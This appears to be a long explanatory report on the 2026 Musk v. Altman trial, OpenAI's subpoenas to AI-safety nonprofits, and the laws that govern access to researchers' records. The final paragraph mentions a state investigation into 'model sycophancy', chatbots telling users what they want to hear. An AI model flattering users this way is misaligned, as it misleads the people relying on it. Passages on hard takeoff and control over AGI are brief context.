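The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Jurors saw hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). From 4 May anyone could listen live, according to *Musk v. Altman trial*, a notice on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Listeners could therefore hear the questions and answers about a document as well as the line from it that made the news.

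### The email about becoming less open

Sutskever wrote the most quoted email in OpenAI's first batch on 2 January 2016, a few weeks after the founding. A GitHub user, sdan (2024), saved the exchange the day after OpenAI posted it. The exchange began when a critic, whose name OpenAI hid, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The critic linked to a blog essay on the subject and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied the same morning.

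The essay was about a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI system improves so quickly that it far outstrips people before anyone can react. Sutskever's one-sentence summary was that if AI does take off this quickly, and building it safely is harder than building it unsafely, publishing everything would let someone unscrupulous with enough hardware use OpenAI's work to build an unsafe AI that takes off. The argument depends on both assumptions. If progress were slow, other people would have time to respond, and if safe AI were no harder to build, a reckless developer would gain nothing by skipping safety.

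Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer it would "make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

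A sympathetic reader will see ordinary prudence in the email, since Sutskever gave a reason for secrecy, tied it to technical progress and put it to his co-founders instead of acting alone. A suspicious reader will notice that OpenAI had publicly declared it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", and that within weeks its leading researcher was privately planning to share less. The only reason he gave for openness in the meantime was that it attracted staff. Someone who had turned down a better-paid job because OpenAI published its work could reasonably feel misled by this.

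Sutskever could have feared a hard takeoff and also noticed that publishing helps with hiring. His remark about recruitment shows that he valued openness partly as a way to attract staff. To show deception, a critic would also need evidence that OpenAI led recruits or donors to believe the openness would last, and the email contains none. OpenAI told the public in its charter of April 2018, more than two years after the email, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

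The email is also a poor defence of everything OpenAI later kept secret, because Sutskever's argument applies only to science that would help someone build a dangerous system. By January 2018 OpenAI already had commercial reasons for secrecy, which do not depend on believing in a hard takeoff. That month another correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI could not compete with Google on funding and might be helping Google "for free" by continuing to do research in the open. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that its writer was "exactly right". According to the January ruling, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence in 2019 to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which the model could not be open source.

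OpenAI quoted the email selectively in the main text of its post, stopping at "not share the science" and putting an ellipsis where the recruitment remark began. It did attach the whole email, and VentureBeat quoted the remark in full. Fortune (2024) stopped where OpenAI had, but its main point, that Musk had signed off on less openness, was still correct.

The email is strong evidence against Musk. He can hardly say that his co-founders hid a plan he approved in writing, although his one-word reply does not show how much secrecy he thought he was accepting. The email is a much weaker response to complaints from recruits, smaller donors or members of the public, who never received it.

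### Brockman's journal

The entries at issue date from September to November 2017. The founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, and they were discussing a "B-corp", their shorthand for a for-profit company with a public purpose. Musk wanted control of it, and the others refused. On 20 September he told them either to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent his assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between.

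The day after the January 2026 ruling, OpenAI published *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which prints lines from Musk's court filing beside longer passages from Brockman's notes. The table compares the main excerpts.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the longer passage adds | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Musk insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | He was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something" | Close to a reversal |
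| "conclusion is we truly want the [for-profit] b-corp" | Sutskever had said his preferences were "not set in stone", and Brockman did not know how they would get there | Softer, but the preference remains |
| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Brockman goes on to draft something else to say: "right now we have these concerns" | A reason to avoid a promise, more than a plan to break one |
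| Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" | A little earlier: "the true answer is that we want him out" | Hardly changed, and perhaps worse |
| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | Brockman wrote this after a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone well | An objection to the idea, not a confession |

The first comparison reflects badly on Musk. His lawyers quoted three words to suggest that he had wanted to keep the nonprofit form, but the full sentence was about leaving it. In the same call he said that the nonprofit should "still exist in some form", so he wasn't proposing to abolish it. The notes don't fully support OpenAI's claim that he agreed to the exact structure it has today, and they are Brockman's record of the conversation, not a recording. Even so, anyone who read only the extract would have misunderstood what Musk was discussing.

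The passage about a lie is harder to judge because "committed" could mean more than one thing. OpenAI says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit OpenAI's staff. Musk's demand for a "commitment to stay" fits that account. But Brockman wrote "committed to the non-profit" and worried about becoming a B-corp three months later, so he must also have been thinking about the legal structure.

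Either way, Brockman was working out what he could honestly say. The entry would be incriminating if he then gave Musk the assurance he had just ruled out, but would count in his favour if he gave the more cautious answer he had drafted. According to Brockman's notes, he and Sutskever told Musk that month that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". That is close to the cautious answer, but it leaves out their decision over breakfast that they would prefer a B-corp.

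In its commentary, OpenAI does not directly address the word "correctly". It says nobody falsely told Musk they had accepted his terms. That may well be true, but Brockman was imagining a different complaint, that they had hidden a continuing wish to go for-profit without him. In the longer passage he pictures a "very nasty fight" over a future conversion, so he is not describing a lie he has already told. Still, he thought Musk would have a fair grievance if they went ahead. Musk's lawyers cut the sentence before its last words, "just without him", which make the grievance more specific.

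Brockman's line about stealing the nonprofit is the most misleading when quoted alone. He called a conversion without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt" as a reason not to do it. A critic can fairly hold him to that standard, since OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees there. However, Musk had left the board by then. According to the ruling, Altman sent him draft terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the cap on investors' profits was, or how much OpenAI was moving out of the nonprofit.

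OpenAI chose what to print. A gap marked "[...]" separates the imagined fight from the notes of what Musk said, and readers cannot tell what Brockman wrote there. OpenAI also left out the entries about money that the judge had quoted the day before. In September Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and in November, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". These entries show that money was one of his considerations, although OpenAI had promised the public that it would not exist for anyone's private gain. They do not prove that money decided the matter, and in September he was also worried that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose".

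Even when the longer passages are taken into account, a serious criticism of Brockman and Sutskever remains: they wanted Musk out, hoped for a for-profit company and knew they were not being fully open with him. But those passages do rule out the cruder reading that Brockman coolly planned a theft and wrote it down.

### What the judge decided about the journal

At summary judgment, the judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion. Gonzalez Rogers therefore only had to decide whether a jury could accept Musk's reading. Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it, so Brockman's state of mind in 2017 mattered. She wrote that his notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about the nonprofit structure.

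Her wording still made the journal look more damning. She quoted the sentence about a lie in full when setting out the facts. In her analysis of the fraud claim, she turned Brockman's conditional worry into a flat statement by dropping "if three months later we're doing b-corp" and writing that he could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie". She also repeated the claim that Musk had insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor", in a section she described as undisputed unless she noted otherwise.

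The judge relied on more than the journal. She let the charitable-trust claim go ahead because there was a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. For the claim against Microsoft, she relied partly on an email from its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who had seen Altman's plans for a commercial venture in March 2018. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". His private candour is useful evidence because he raised the question years before the lawsuit, though it shows what he suspected rather than what OpenAI had promised Musk.

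Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, overstated the ruling. He told Bloomberg Government that it confirmed "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). The judge had found only that there was enough evidence for a trial, and the law required her to read that evidence in Musk's favour.

### Answering in court

Musk's lawyers and OpenAI both picked short passages out of a large record, much as bloggers did with the stolen climate emails. But in a lawsuit the writer has to explain himself under oath, and the other side's lawyers have the same documents. The judge also hears arguments about what the jury should see, and in March 2026 she dealt with a series of requests on that question in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

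Brockman said at the trial that the line about stealing the nonprofit concerned whether to remove Musk from the board, according to the TechCrunch report *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. He described his other reflections as an attempt to work out whether his work would satisfy him. Lopatto, who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Brockman said removing Musk had felt right for the mission but wrong personally, so he and Sutskever decided against it. The journal supports this explanation, since Brockman recorded in the same notes Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out".

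This testimony was better evidence than readers of the Climategate emails had in the first weeks, when the accused could explain themselves but nobody could question them under oath. But the witness was a defendant describing his own motives more than eight years later, and he held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $30 billion. A lawyer can test his explanation against the documents but cannot find out what the defendant was thinking in 2017.

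Musk's deposition also produced evidence that the emails alone could not have provided. He testified that in 2017 he had "started to suspect that he was being swindled." OpenAI used this to argue that he had not relied on the founders' assurances and had known enough to sue years earlier.

People outside the case had less protection. OpenAI published Brockman's notes in its own defence, and they include Musk's complaints that named donors didn't care enough to visit the office. Those donors weren't part of the dispute and had no lawyer representing them in it. OpenAI also subpoenaed nonprofits in the same case.

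### Safety and embarrassment

Several of the documents matter to safety researchers regardless of the lawsuit. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The argument is sincere, though a hostile reader can call it an excuse for joining a race. Its known weakness is that every developer who accepts it gives the others a reason to keep going. The public had a legitimate interest in learning that OpenAI's founders started from that premise.

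The 2017 negotiations were partly about who would control AGI. In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI says that it refused to give Musk "unilateral control". In September 2017, Sutskever warned Musk in an email that the proposed structure could leave him with absolute power over AGI. In the same email, he questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive. Musk replied that this was "the final straw". People who quote the email only against Musk leave out Sutskever's concerns about Altman.

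OpenAI added in January 2026 that Musk had talked about his children controlling AGI. The claim would be important if true, but OpenAI presented it as a recollection and did not quote a note from the time.

Sutskever testified in his deposition that in 2023 he had written a long memo to OpenAI's independent directors accusing Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying. Much of the memo was based on material from another executive. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but lawyers later questioned him about it under oath. The memo was mainly about management and honesty, not a dangerous model, but it bears on safety because a board cannot oversee the development of AGI if it cannot trust what the chief executive tells it. Its value as evidence about Altman is limited because Sutskever wanted him gone and relied partly on second-hand information.

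Other material was mostly embarrassing. Brockman's question whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose and Musk's threatening message just before the trial reveal little about AI risk. According to The Ringer (2026), Musk sent the message after Brockman rebuffed his approach about a settlement. Brockman's line about a billion dollars is also embarrassing, but it is relevant to whether personal gain influenced the people running a charity.

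### The verdict and the announced appeal

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. As an *advisory jury*, they could not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims that day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. According to The American Bazaar, she said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss "on the spot".

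The jurors answered only the questions about the *statute of limitations*, the deadline for bringing a claim. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counted back from the lawsuit, these limits meant that any harm had to occur after 5 August 2021 for the first count and 5 August 2022 for the second; a third count had a cut-off of 14 November 2021. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Brockman had meant to deceive Musk.

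On the question the jurors did decide, other documents probably mattered more than the journal. Musk could not have read Brockman's journal before discovery, but he had received the draft terms in 2018 and the draft announcement in 2019. In September 2020 he complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Jurors do not have to give reasons, so only they know which of these persuaded them.

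Each side then claimed more than the jury had found. Musk objected that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he also wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Law360, a legal news service, also went beyond the questions the jurors answered when it wrote in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust.

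Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported in the summer of 2026 that xAI had appealed to that court in a separate trade secrets case. It reported only Musk's promise to appeal in the charity lawsuit.

The timing of Musk's appeal may depend on the rest of the lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into two phases, and in January the second still contained competition and false-advertising claims against OpenAI and OpenAI's counterclaims. A party usually cannot appeal until the court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. The jury's verdict was also only advisory. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, as saying that such verdicts technically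 have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would first have to consider whether Musk sued in time, and if they agreed that he did not, they would not need to decide what Brockman meant.

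## Outsiders drawn in: subpoenas, public-records requests and official investigations

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man came to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma with two subpoenas from OpenAI. One was for Johnston and the other was for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, of which he was the founder and only employee. OpenAI had issued them in the Musk lawsuit, in which Johnston had no part. He was in California at the time, so his roommate texted him about the visit, and he received the subpoenas by email.

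Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits had received similar subpoenas. The others she named were Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. All of them had objected to OpenAI's restructuring plan.

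### What OpenAI demanded

The best-documented subpoena went to Encode, a group with three full-time staff. Encode had worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to disclose more about safety and protects their whistleblowers. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, made the subpoena public in October 2025, after the governor signed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by posting the full list of demands so that people could judge for themselves. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine in *OpenAI #15*.

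Six of the nine requests concerned Musk or the attempt to buy OpenAI in February 2025. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk had helped found or fund Encode, steered its lobbying, or been involved in an open letter to OpenAI. Two of the six also covered contacts with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute.

The other three requests were much broader. OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with dates and amounts, and for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure. It also asked for everything Encode had on SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", listing contacts with Musk as only one example. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly got similar requests about two other California bills, one on AI safety and one that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

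Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, but OpenAI asked him to identify all his funders and hand over everything he had about its governance and investors. He said this amounted in practice to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* restated this as a demand for all his communications with such people. That differs slightly from the request as thezvi summarised it, which specified subjects rather than correspondents.

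Johnston was right about the effect, though. With another group, he had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. If he had handed over everything he held on OpenAI's governance, the company would have learned who those former employees were.

Some of the coverage was unfair to OpenAI. Landymore's headline for Futurism, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, makes the delivery of court papers sound like a threatening visit. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, which Calvin found alarming. Kwon said that deputies often work part-time as process servers and that this one had phoned ahead to arrange a time. Field reports that Calvin was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

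### OpenAI's defence

Kwon said that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who was suing it for his own benefit, and that it wanted to know who was funding the groups that had taken his side. Encode had filed an *amicus brief*, an argument submitted to the court by an outsider to the case. Kwon wrote that "for a safety policy organization to side with Elon" raised legitimate questions. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that a request for "all" documents is standard language, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate to narrow.

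OpenAI had more reason for its subpoenas than its critics allowed. The company had countersued Musk, accusing him of a campaign to damage it that included a sham takeover bid, and in August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had to answer those claims (Malay Mail, 2025). Evidence that Musk had secretly funded attacks on OpenAI by apparently independent charities would have been relevant. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of the groups against the restructuring, accepted that the company could ask third parties about this, as long as its requests were narrow and well founded. Even thezvi, who called the affair "paranoid lawfare", did not fault OpenAI for asking about donations from Musk.

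But OpenAI had little reason to suspect most of the recipients. According to Particle News, six of the seven groups had no involvement in the lawsuit, and the seventh, Encode, had only filed an amicus brief. Page pointed out that the brief contained information about Encode's funding, although Kwon complained that the group had not fully disclosed it. Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk. The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception because Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, but the gift was public and a decade old by the time of the subpoenas.

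Kwon was also suspicious because some of the groups were new, and he described The Midas Project as "suddenly newly formed". Johnston answered that it had existed for 19 months and had never taken money from Musk. Nineteen months before October 2025 is about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the date. The timing is still weak evidence of collusion, because OpenAI's restructuring was bound to attract new critics and Johnston's group had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year.

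The link to Musk also cannot explain the request about SB 53, a bill that would regulate OpenAI. While legislators were still debating the bill, OpenAI asked for every message about it from Encode, which was lobbying for it. OpenAI could have asked only for Encode's contacts with Musk about the bill. Perhaps the lawyers drafted the requests as broadly as they could and nobody at the company stopped them. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered technology lawsuits for two decades, thought this plausible but not much of an excuse. Kwon did not offer that explanation and called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation".

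His colleague Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed publicly. Achiam wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so possibly risked his whole career. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could lose people's trust if it even seemed to be going after "the little guy".

### What the subpoenas cost, and what the court decided

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, and every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech." This is his account, and the other insurers may have had different reasons, but an underwriter would naturally hesitate to cover a one-person organisation just subpoenaed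 by one of the world's most valuable companies.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expected the requests to have a chilling effect because both answering and fighting them would mean long searches and large legal bills. The groups themselves were not silenced. Calvin and Johnston both spoke out, and the publicity probably brought *The OpenAI Files* new readers. The people most likely to fall silent were potential sources, such as any OpenAI employee who was thinking of talking to Johnston and now knew that the company might demand his messages. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that her foundation was concerned about what would happen to charitable assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She complained to Field that the subpoenas had become the story instead.

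The record does not fully support the common claim that a judge rebuked OpenAI over these subpoenas. In August 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that their requests for documents about Musk's bid were targeted and "span weeks, not years". On 29 August, a magistrate judge stopped further discovery into the $97.4 billion offer and any part Meta played in it, saying it must wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge, probably in the same order, reconsidering an earlier permission after seeing the scope of what OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

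This supports the view that OpenAI was asking for too much. But the judge was dealing with discovery about the bid, and no court appears to have ruled on the demands for Encode's messages about SB 53 or for Johnston's sources. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to his lawyers' written objection. Kwon confirmed that Encode had denied having some of the documents and refused to produce others, and wrote that discovery was now closed.

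### What a recipient can argue

OpenAI's silence was enough to end the matter under Rule 45, the federal rule on subpoenas. Lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. Someone who receives one for documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and need not hand over the disputed documents unless the other side gets a court order. Anyone who ignores the subpoena risks being held in contempt. A small nonprofit that knows this can protect itself with a letter, at least until the other side goes to court. Johnston learned only from his lawyer that he did not have to produce everything.

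If the dispute reaches a judge, the recipient can ask for the subpoena to be *quashed*, or cancelled. According to a 2026 ruling by a federal court in Northern California, published by FindLaw, a judge must quash or modify a subpoena that allows too little time, makes someone travel too far, demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden. Whether a burden is undue depends mostly on how relevant the documents are and whether the party seeking them could get them more easily elsewhere. The court must also protect outsiders from significant expense if it orders them to comply.

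Large companies make the same arguments. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI subpoenaed Meta about Musk's bid, Meta called the request overly burdensome and said that it had not joined the bid, so OpenAI should ask those who had. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs wanted to question Benjamin Mann, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. In *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), he argued that he knew nothing about OpenAI that the company could not supply, that the plaintiffs had not tried asking it first, and that testifying would be too great a burden given his personal responsibilities.

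Encode could have made the same argument, since OpenAI was free to ask Musk about his dealings with the group. The argument is weaker when a litigant suspects an opponent of concealing something, because the litigant will then want a third party's copy. Musk's side said it lacked documents about the bid because those communications were mostly oral, and OpenAI answered that this made questioning the people involved even more important.

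Advocacy groups can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to associate for political ends. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court prevented a state from obtaining a civil rights organisation's membership list, because members identified earlier had lost their jobs and received threats. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states applied the principle to discovery, after couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage requested the internal messages of the campaign behind it. Under the court's test, a group must first show that disclosure would be likely to deter people from joining it or speaking freely within it. The side seeking the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that its request is narrow and that it cannot get the information another way.

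OpenAI would have had trouble meeting that test for Encode's donor list or its internal discussions of SB 53. But the court in *Perry* protected only messages among the core group planning the campaign. Calvin complained in particular about having to hand over texts and emails with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, which might have fallen outside that protection. The messages of a safety researcher who informally advises a campaign might also be unprotected.

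### Two cases about researchers' papers

US federal law has no general privilege for researchers like the one for lawyers and their clients. Judges decide case by case, and two well-known disputes had opposite outcomes.

In 1998 Microsoft was fighting the US government's claim that it had illegally suppressed competition from Netscape, a rival browser maker. Two business professors, Michael Cusumano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Yoffie of Harvard, were about to publish a book on Netscape, for which they had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees in confidence. Microsoft subpoenaed their notes, tapes and transcripts, hoping to show that Netscape's own mistakes had caused its decline, but the professors refused to hand them over.

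In *Cusumano v. Microsoft*, the appeals court in Boston ruled for the professors even though it accepted that the material was relevant. The court held that academics who gather information for publication deserve protection similar to that of journalists, because people will stop confiding in them if any litigant can read the notes. Microsoft could also question the Netscape employees directly. The decision is not binding in California, but it is the obvious precedent for someone like Johnston, whose report relied on confidential interviews with people at a company.

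In a lawsuit over the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, BP obtained more than 3,000 confidential emails from scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a private research centre in Massachusetts. Woods Hole scientists had helped to measure how fast oil was escaping from BP's well after the rig exploded in 2010, and the US government then sued BP for penalties that depended on the number of barrels spilled. Two of the scientists, Christopher Reddy and Richard Camilli, wrote in the *Boston Globe* in June 2012 that they had given BP more than 50,000 pages of documents, data and algorithms, which they thought was everything it needed to check their result. BP wanted their private correspondence as well, and they handed over the emails after a court weighed the company's need against the burden on them.

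Reddy and Camilli feared that BP would use their half-formed thoughts to discredit a finding that had since passed peer review. BP also had a legitimate argument that a court should know if the scientists had privately thought their method was unreliable, since the company stood to pay billions of dollars based on estimates like theirs.

Microsoft had other witnesses, but only the Woods Hole team could explain how it had arrived at its figure. The professors had also promised their sources confidentiality, whereas the oceanographers wanted to protect their own deliberations, and judges have generally been less sympathetic to that. If someone sues an AI company over a harmful model, a safety researcher who interviewed its staff will be in a position like Cusumano's. One who tested the model will be closer to Reddy and Camilli, and can expect a request for the messages in which the team argued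 about the result.

Promises of confidentiality are weaker still in criminal cases. In 2012 and 2013, the court that protected Cusumano allowed the US government to obtain some of Boston College's recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland for a British police investigation into a murder. The interviewers had told each subject that the tapes would stay secret until that person died.

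### Records held by public bodies

People can use freedom-of-information requests to seek records from public bodies without a lawsuit. In the UK, the requester does not have to give a reason, and the body normally has 20 working days to answer. The AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced AI models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its records fall under the Freedom of Information Act. Whether a message is covered depends on whether it concerns official business, so an institute employee who discusses a model's test results with a colleague on a personal WhatsApp account may be creating a record that someone can request.

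The law also covers conversations with chatbots. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, the minister who then ran the department. His questions included which podcasts he should appear on. The disclosure was harmless, but few people expect a journalist to read what they ask a chatbot at work.

A public body can refuse a request if finding the material would take too long or if an exemption applies. Several exemptions matter for AI research:

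- A department can withhold material about the making of government policy. Other public bodies can withhold advice and discussion if a designated senior person reasonably thinks that releasing it would inhibit frank exchanges.
- Information from or about the security services has absolute protection, which is relevant to an institute that tests models for help with weapons and cyberattacks.
- Commercial secrets and information that an outsider supplied in confidence may cover much of what AI companies send the institute.
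- A public body can usually remove the names of junior staff and other personal data.
- Since October 2014 the Act has had an exemption for continuing research. It covers information from a research programme whose results someone intends to publish, if early release would be likely to harm the programme or the people in it.

Universities pressed for the research exemption after the wave of requests to the climate unit in East Anglia. Under this exemption, as under those for policy and frank discussion, a public body must still release material if the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the interest in secrecy. The exemption protects research that is still under way, so it is most useful for unpublished data and drafts. It is much less likely to cover an email in which one researcher insults another, and it no longer applies once the research programme is over.

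The US has one federal public-records law and fifty state ones. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers executive agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the counterpart to the British institute. Agencies can use the Act's exemption for internal deliberations to withhold candid discussions that came before a decision, if they reasonably foresee harm from releasing them. That exemption covers messages within or between agencies, so an official's exchange with someone at an AI company will usually fall outside it, although the company may be able to keep its commercial information out of the release. The Act does not apply to Congress, and accepting a federal grant does not make a private university subject to it.

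State universities are subject to their state's public-records law, and courts have interpreted these laws very differently. The leading case on researchers' emails concerns Michael Mann, who worked at the University of Virginia from 1999 to 2005. In January 2011 the American Tradition Institute, a group that opposed climate regulation, asked the university for his correspondence from those years. The university released about 1,800 emails and withheld about 12,000, citing an exemption in the state's law for information "of a proprietary nature" that academics produce in their research.

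The dispute was over the meaning of "proprietary". The institute argued that the word covered only information with commercial value, and emails between climatologists have little. In April 2014 the Supreme Court of Virginia sided with the university. The judges thought the legislature had wanted to keep public universities from falling behind private ones, and not only financially. If every email were open to inspection, a university might find it harder to recruit staff, and its researchers would think and write less freely.

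That ruling gave academics in Virginia strong protection, but scientists elsewhere cannot count on it. A related group asked the University of Arizona for the emails of Malcolm Hughes, who had worked with Mann on the temperature reconstruction, and in 2016 a judge there ordered their release. Colleagues like these hold copies of some of the same messages, so an email protected at one university can still be released by another.

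This applies to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI risks that about a hundred experts write under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British institute has provided its secretariat. An email about how strongly to word a finding may therefore be in the records of a British government department, a British university and an American state university, each under a different law, and also in the mailbox of a professor at Stanford, a private university. Like the IPCC's assessments, the report is an attractive target because governments cite it and its authors have to agree on a text. Neither the report nor the institute has yet faced a controversy like the one at East Anglia, but nothing in the law rules one out.

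### Demands from legislators and regulators

Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, also sought Mann's emails. In April 2010 he used a law against defrauding taxpayers to order the university to hand over documents on Mann's research grants, including his correspondence with 39 other scientists. A judge set the order aside because Cuccinelli had not explained what the alleged fraud was, and in 2012 the state's Supreme Court held that the law did not let him make such demands of a state university. By then the university had reportedly spent more than half a million dollars on the case.

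Congressional committees are harder to resist because they can subpoena documents for any legitimate legislative purpose, do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, and are rarely stopped by courts from publishing what they obtain. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, demanded several years of communications from researchers who studied online disinformation, including teams at Stanford and the University of Washington. During the 2020 election, the two universities and other organisations had jointly tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. Jordan wanted to know whether the government had used the researchers to censor Americans. Stanford received a subpoena in April 2023. The University of Washington is a state university, so its team also had to handle public-records requests.

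That November the committee's staff published a report that quoted extensively from the researchers' emails. In one, from July 2020, an employee of the Atlantic Council, a think tank that took part, told colleagues that they had set up the partnership at the request of the government's cybersecurity agency. The researchers said the idea had come from students who had interned at the agency. The email should be taken seriously because a participant wrote it at the time and had no obvious motive to exaggerate the government's role to his colleagues. It does not show that officials decided which posts to report, or that the companies had to remove them. The companies took no action on most of the links the project sent them.

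A committee's members choose which documents to publish, write the commentary and decide when to release them, and no opponent has an equal right to present the rest of the file. Answering the demands was also expensive, and Stanford's legal bills reportedly ran into the millions. By mid-2024 the group that had led the project had lost its best-known staff. The investigation may not have been the only cause, because the group had also been short of funding. The university denied that it was closing the group.

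On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served a subpoena on OpenAI. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, reports that the coalition wanted documents on the company's advertising, its handling of health data, its treatment of children and old people, and "model sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Safety researchers also study sycophancy, so the demand could well reach their discussions of it, although the published description lists topics and does not mention emails or chats.

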